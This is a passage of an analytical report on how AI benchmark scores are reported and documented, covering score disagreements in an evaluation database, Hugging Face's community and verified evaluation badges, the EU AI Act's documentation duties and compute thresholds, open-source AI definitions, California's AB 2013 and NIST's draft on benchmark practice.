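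The 98.2% single-source figure is too high if other scores exist that nobody has added to the database. Outside scores are concentrated on well-known tests. On MMLU-Pro, 41% of the models had results from at least two organizations, and 19 organizations had reported results for GPT-5. For agent benchmarks, 15.1% of the reporting came only from the developer, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. Outside scores would be especially useful for agent tests because those tests depend on many undisclosed choices.

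The program divides the difference between the highest and lowest scores in each group by the length of the scale, and counts the scores as disagreeing if the result exceeds 0.05. For LLaMA-65B on MMLU, the result is (63.7 − 48.8) ÷ 100 = 0.149. Scores disagreed in 94 of the 181 groups.

The 181 groups are a small and selective basis for a claim about test scores in general. They make up 0.4% of the combinations in the study, and several organizations are most likely to have tested the same model when it is popular. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower rate of disagreement, 7.2%, for all pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporting party. That is about 65 of roughly 900 pairs. The two rates have different denominators, although the paper treats them as equivalent. For many of the 900 pairs, the parties probably reported no metric in common, so their scores could not count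 as disagreeing.

Chance can also produce a disagreement, because the threshold is the same for every test. On a 30-question mathematics test, two extra correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points. Mistakes in matching names produce more disagreements. When the researchers checked samples of 200 names, the program had identified 98.3% of the models correctly, but only 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks. If it confuses two benchmarks, it may compare their scores and report a false disagreement. It also merges some compressed versions of a model with the original.

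For example, the paper lists two MMLU-Pro scores for "Llama 3.2", 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organizations may well have tested different models.

Testers tend to get closer to a published score when they deliberately try to reproduce it. Epoch AI's results for eight leading models on GPQA Diamond were all within 3 points of the published scores. The 51.9% figure is better evidence that scores with the same labels often come from different tests than that developers misreport their results.

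### Missing from the database or never disclosed

Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs that had both a first-party and a third-party score. On average, the third-party records had 16.6% of the basic settings filled in and the first-party records had 0.0%. The researchers conclude that developers document their tests worse than independent evaluators do.

Scores from independent testers and scores from developers can reach the database by different routes. An independent tester who uses lm-eval or Inspect can convert a log that contains the settings. A developer's score often comes from a table in a paper or on a web page. If a developer gives a temperature of 0.6 in the appendix of a technical report and a contributor copies only the table of scores, the database will have a blank for the temperature even though it is in the report.

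A rate of zero makes this explanation more likely. At least a few developers, such as IBM and AI21 Labs, publish the details of their tests. If any of the 180 pairs came from such a developer, the database must have missed some published settings. To find out how many, someone would have to check a sample of the blanks against the original documents.

The 2025 Transparency Index did search the documents, and found that 11 of 13 companies had not published the code and prompts for their capability tests. Non-disclosure is therefore common, but the gap between 0.0% and 16.6% does not measure how common it is. Independent testers' records were also missing five-sixths of the basic settings.

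### Scores on the model's own page

Community Evals stores each score in a small file in a folder named `.eval_results`, and the website displays the score on the model's page and in the benchmark's ranking. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes submissions as "transparent, versioned, and reproducible". The site keeps a history of changes to the files, but an entry with only the three required items (the dataset, the task and the value) does not contain enough information to repeat a test.

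Even the value of a reported score can be ambiguous. Hugging Face's documentation lists 20.90 for the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and 0.412 for the benchmark GPQA. The first is evidently a percentage and the second a fraction, but the format has no field for the scale. Every Eval Ever can record the minimum and maximum score.

To register a benchmark, the owner of a dataset adds a configuration file named `eval.yaml` and asks Hugging Face to put the dataset on an approved list. The file names the tasks and can name one program to run them. If that program is Inspect, the file must also specify which fields contain the question and the answer, how the model should produce its answer and how to score it. The file for Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has instructions for the model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence level, and specifies OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. Files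 for other programs can be much shorter. One for the 2026 AIME questions has only a title, a short description, the program's name and one task.

Anyone can submit a score for any model by opening a pull request, a proposed change that the model's owner can accept or reject. The score appears immediately with a "community" badge. According to Hugging Face, the owner can remove it by closing the request, and a benchmark's maintainers can hide a model whose results they dispute. These rules help to remove false scores, but they also let an owner remove an accurate score that makes the model look bad. Readers who see only the ranking would not know that a score had been removed.

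A "verified" badge requires a digital token from a run on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect. The token links the score to a run on a known system, which makes it hard to invent a number. But the published conditions do not require a second run, or that someone other than the developer start the first one. Hugging Face therefore overstates what the badge shows when its launch post says that such badges "prove that the results can be reproduced" and its *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* calls these results "independently verified". A model that had trained on the test questions could also earn the badge.

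The "verified" mark on Evaluation Cards has a different meaning. It goes to results that an organization submits through its own Hugging Face account, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, and confirms who sent the score. A developer can therefore have a "verified" score that no outsider has checked.

Community Evals is still small. Hugging Face began with a shortlist of four benchmarks. The *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026*, from its evaluation team, OpenEvals, covers 11 and includes scores for open models only. The documentation describes the feature as a work in progress. Every Eval Ever has records for about 200 times as many benchmarks, because it accepts results from almost any source and doesn't require benchmark owners to register.

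The two projects can exchange data. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that turns the longer records into Hugging Face's short files for MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K. The converter first checks whether the model's page already has a score for the same task and flags any conflict. A person must then approve the submission. Each score links back to the full record, where readers can find the temperature if the tester supplied it.

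### Whether another format changes what developers report

Neither project gives developers much reason to reveal settings they would rather keep private, and a new format could add to the work of people who already report their tests well. Reuel and colleagues accept part of this criticism, noting that earlier forms and checklists did not spread widely and that another standard would not solve the problem by itself. Like Batzner and colleagues, they respond that converters do most of the reporting work and that a partly filled record is still useful.

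Converting results for the database works well for people who use lm-eval, because they can share the log with a few commands. It works much less well for scores in papers, which make up most of the database, because a converter can't extract a setting that the paper leaves out. A company with its own private test software would have to write a converter and then decide to publish the log. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that developers may continue to omit test settings, especially for closed models.

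Evaluation Cards might put some pressure on developers by making gaps in their documentation visible. Its simplified view displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented" beside a score, and EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* asks developers to supply the temperature, the output limit and the harness. But 96.5% of results have a gap, so one more is unlikely to embarrass a developer. The site also gives no grades, partly because Reuel and colleagues worry that developers would present a well-documented test as a good one.

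Hugging Face has more influence because developers want their models to appear in its rankings. It could refuse to rank scores reported without their settings, which would give developers a reason to publish the settings. It would then probably receive fewer scores, particularly from outsiders who copy them out of papers and can't find the settings. Both projects have so far chosen to collect more scores rather than more complete ones. Reuel and colleagues plan to track how complete the records are over time, and a rise from 0.0% in the developers' own records would be the clearest sign that the approach is working.

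## What laws and definitions of openness require

A law can require developers to report how they tested a model, while the websites that collect scores can only encourage them to. A model may also not qualify as "open source" under a definition of openness if its developer withholds too much. These laws and definitions set out what developers should disclose, but they aren't evidence of what developers do disclose. They cover how a developer built a model in far more detail than how anyone tested it.

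### Four duties under the EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can do a wide range of tasks. The provider is whoever puts the model on the EU market under its own name, even if it is based outside the EU or charges nothing. If a developer uploads a model to a site such as Hugging Face, the provider is still the developer, not the site.

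The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, gives providers four duties:

- to keep technical documentation, including the testing process and "the results of its evaluation", and hand it to authorities on request;
- to give documentation to firms that build the model into their own products;
- to have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the content used for training.

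Only the last of these duties guarantees information that any reader of a model card can see. Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documentation. The European Union's *Annex XI* covers documentation for authorities and includes the number of parameters, the training data and the computation used, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". *Annex XII* covers documentation for firms that build on the model and includes the number of parameters and the type and origin of the data, but not the computation.

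### What the documentation form asks for

Most of the detail is in a form that accompanies the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Firms that build on a model receive their part of the form without asking. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, must request its part, and national authorities must make their requests through the AI Office.

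The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* also sets a different precision for each recipient. If DeepSeek filled it in for DeepSeek-V3, the entries would be roughly these:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 6.7 × 10¹¹ | 500 billion to 1 trillion | 500 billion to 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 1 × 10¹³ | – |
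| Training computation | 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ operations | – |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and about 1 × 10⁵ chip-days | 1 to 3 months | – |
| Active parameters | No field | No field | No field |
| Test results | No field | No field | No field |

For DeepSeek-V3, national authorities would see a token count about a third too low, because 14.8 trillion rounds to 10 trillion at one significant figure. A firm would see only a range for the total parameters, so it could not tell DeepSeek-V3 from a dense model of the same size, which needs about 18 times as much computation per token.

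Authorities could work out the number of active parameters indirectly, because the form has a field for the computation the model needs to do a stated task. For example, generating 100,000 tokens with DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, and dividing that by the number of tokens and then by two gives 37 billion active parameters. The provider does not have to give this figure to the firms that will pay for the computation. This matters most with a closed model, because those firms can't check its files.

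The form has no field for test results, which is harder to explain because Article 53 expressly includes them in the documentation. It has fields for the size of the test data and for extra materials, such as evaluation code, that the provider has chosen to release. But a provider could fill in every field without recording a single score, prompt or temperature. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether such a form would satisfy the article.

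### The public summary of training content

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest in the data. Providers list the main data collections and describe the other sources in prose. They also name the domains that supplied the most website text, generally the top 10%.

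They also give the amount of text, but only as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 falls in the highest range. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom, so a reader can't use that range to estimate training computation. The template has no place for computation or test scores.

The summary could help readers spot possible contamination if a provider lists a dataset known to contain test questions. A list of websites rarely helps with this, because people copy benchmark questions to many sites.

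### The two thresholds

Training computation largely determines which models these duties cover. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. These criteria are indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if it took 10²⁴ operations to train.

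The Commission based the threshold on models with about a billion parameters, but its own examples show that parameter count is a poor guide to whether a model exceeds it. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10²² operations, which is below the threshold, while one with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³, which is above it.

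The Commission counts repeated text each time a model trains on it. In one example, a developer trains a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the Commission uses 10 trillion tokens in its calculation. The documentation form asks for the size of the data but doesn't mention repeats, so the same developer might enter 61 billion there.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must assess and reduce the risks. The provider can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, for instance by submitting benchmark results. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations.

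Providers may estimate their computation with an error of up to 30%, which covers most of the differences between the short formula and fuller counts. For DeepSeek-V3, including attention and the extra prediction module raises the estimate to about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, still well below the 10²⁵ threshold. Using total instead of active parameters would wrongly put the model above it. The formula in the guidelines uses total parameters, but only for dense models. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, is above the threshold at about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

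For the 10²³ threshold, a provider counts only the computation that directly changes the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it also counts other computation that improved the model, such as generating synthetic text, even if it later discarded some of that text.

The 8-billion-parameter model discussed earlier trains on a trillion tokens from a 400-billion-parameter teacher. Its own training takes about 5 × 10²² operations, which is below the lower threshold. If the teacher generated 10 trillion tokens and the developer kept the best tenth, generating all 10 trillion took 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which brings the model close to the higher threshold. The computation used to train the teacher doesn't count, and neither does computation used to generate publicly accessible text.

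### The exemption for open-source models

Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare documentation for authorities or for other firms. Those outside the EU also do not need to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content because, as the European Commission notes, releasing a model under an open licence may reveal little about its data.

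To qualify, a provider must meet conditions on licensing, payment and public information. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies above a certain number of users to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama 3.1 licence does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Narrow safety restrictions are acceptable if they are proportionate and don't single out particular users.

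The provider can't charge for the model, make it free only for academics, or offer it only on its own website with advertisements, but it can sell optional support.

The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. None of this requires a token count, a computation figure or a benchmark score, since the developer can describe capabilities in words.

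The Act's justification is that open release already makes a model highly transparent. Outsiders can count an open model's parameters and partly check its test results, but they can't tell from the weights how many tokens it was trained on.

A model that poses systemic risk loses the exemption, even if its licence is open. Either its licence or its training computation would disqualify Llama 3.1 405B.

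The Act rarely applies to people who fine-tune an open model. Under the guidelines, they normally become providers only if they use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a five-thousandth of the threshold. Most modified models on Hugging Face are therefore probably outside these rules. Anyone who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification.

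### After the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change these duties. The Commission's online text marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Article 53. The Omnibus did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order the provider to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

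The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers who had not published the training summary or had ignored informal questions. A year after the duty to publish began, many developers had published only cursory information or none.

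Firms that build on a model can now complain to the AI Office if the provider's documentation is inadequate. This is little help to a firm that builds on an exempt open model, because the provider doesn't owe it any documentation.

### The dispute over whether open source includes the data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves licences for open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition is much stricter than the EU's exemption. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights and the complete code for training and running the model, including the code for filtering data and for testing.

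The developer may keep some of the training data private but must describe all of it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The description must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected and processed it. The developer must also list the data that others can download or buy and say where to get it.

OSI argued that requiring developers to release all the training data would limit open-source AI to models trained on freely shareable material. Privacy law prevents a hospital from publishing patient records, for example, and copyright law may allow a developer to train on a text but not to redistribute it. People can also modify a model without the original data by training it further.

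The Free Software Foundation disagreed, saying that a machine-learning application is free only if its training data and the scripts that process the data give users the same freedoms as the software. It accepted that there can be good moral reasons to withhold medical data, but would still call the resulting application nonfree. Other critics objected that nobody can fully study a model without seeing its training data.

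The critics have the stronger argument on test scores. Searching the training text is the most direct way to find out whether it contained the test questions, and even a very good description of the text doesn't make that possible. OSI's lists help when others can still obtain the data, but web pages change and disappear. OSI's case is stronger on modification, since people routinely fine-tune models without the original data.

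The Model Openness Framework, which researchers working with the Linux Foundation proposed in 2024, avoids a single yes-or-no answer by defining three classes:

- Class III, Open Model: the architecture, final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and cards describing the model and the data.
- Class II, Open Tooling: all of this, plus the code for training, running and testing the model, and the evaluation data.
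- Class I, Open Science: all of this, plus the training data, weights saved during training and a research paper.

Developers have to release the parts under suitable open licences. Even the lowest class, Class III, includes evaluation results, which OSI's definition doesn't require. The code that produced them comes only with Class II, so others may be unable to reproduce a Class III model's scores exactly.

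### One open-weight and one fully open model

DeepSeek released an updated DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. It appears to qualify for the EU exemption, because it is free, its architecture is public and its training computation is below 10²⁵ operations. It doesn't meet OSI's definition, since DeepSeek published neither its full training code nor a detailed account of its data. It nearly meets Class III of the Model Openness Framework but seems to lack a data card.

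Ai2 released Olmo 3 with its weights, training text, code and intermediate versions. The release fits Class I and should satisfy OSI's definition, which an earlier OLMo model met when OSI tested the definition. An outsider can count the training tokens and search the training text for test questions.

The AI Act would treat the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, much like DeepSeek-V3. Training the Olmo model took roughly 10²⁴ operations, which is between the two thresholds, and its permissive licence would exempt it from the documentation duties. Ai2 may have no duties at all, because it is a non-profit and the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". A reader who learns that a model is "open source" under EU law therefore can't tell whether its training data and test code are public.

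### California's data law and the American draft on testing

California's Assembly Bill 2013 required developers to publish a summary of their training data by January 2026. It covers free and paid generative AI systems released since 2022 that the public in California can use. It has no exception for open-source models, so it appears to include open-weight releases. Developers have to describe the sources, state whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and give the number of data points, at least as a general range. The law doesn't require them to report parameter counts, computation or test scores.

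Unlike the EU guidelines, the California law has no computation threshold for people who modify a model. It can apply to a developer who fine-tunes a model if the result works materially differently and is available to the public. A small company whose fine-tuning falls below the EU threshold may therefore have to provide a data summary in California.

*Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers how to test a model and report the results. NIST announced the draft on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. It does not seem to have published a final version.

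The draft covers how to define what to measure and choose benchmarks, how to run the tests, and how to analyse and report the results. NIST wrote it for technical staff at developers, outside testers and companies that use AI, to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. The practices are voluntary, so a developer can omit the prompt or the harness from a model card without breaking any rule.

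NIST's draft also covers agents. A July 2026 guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover agent tests and refers readers to NIST's draft and other documents for questions such as how to design the scaffold. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on how reliably agents perform.

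### Which text requires which item

| Text | Parameters | Training tokens | Training computation | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, documentation duties | Number to AI Office; range to national authorities and firms | To authorities on request | To authorities on request | To authorities on request, but the form has no field |
| AI Act, exempt open-source model | Weights public | Not required, apart from the summary | Not required | Not required |
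| AI Act, public summary | Not required | Public, as one of three ranges | Not required | Not required |
| OSI definition | Weights public | Data described in full; number not specified | Not specified; training code public | Not required, but testing code public |
| Model Openness Framework, Class III | Weights public | Data card | Not specified | Public |
| Model Openness Framework, Class I | Weights public, with intermediate versions | Data public, so anyone can count | Not specified; training code public | Public, with code and test data |
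| California's AB 2013 | Not required | Number of data points public; a range is enough | Not required | Not required |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | – | – | – | Voluntary advice on testing and reporting |
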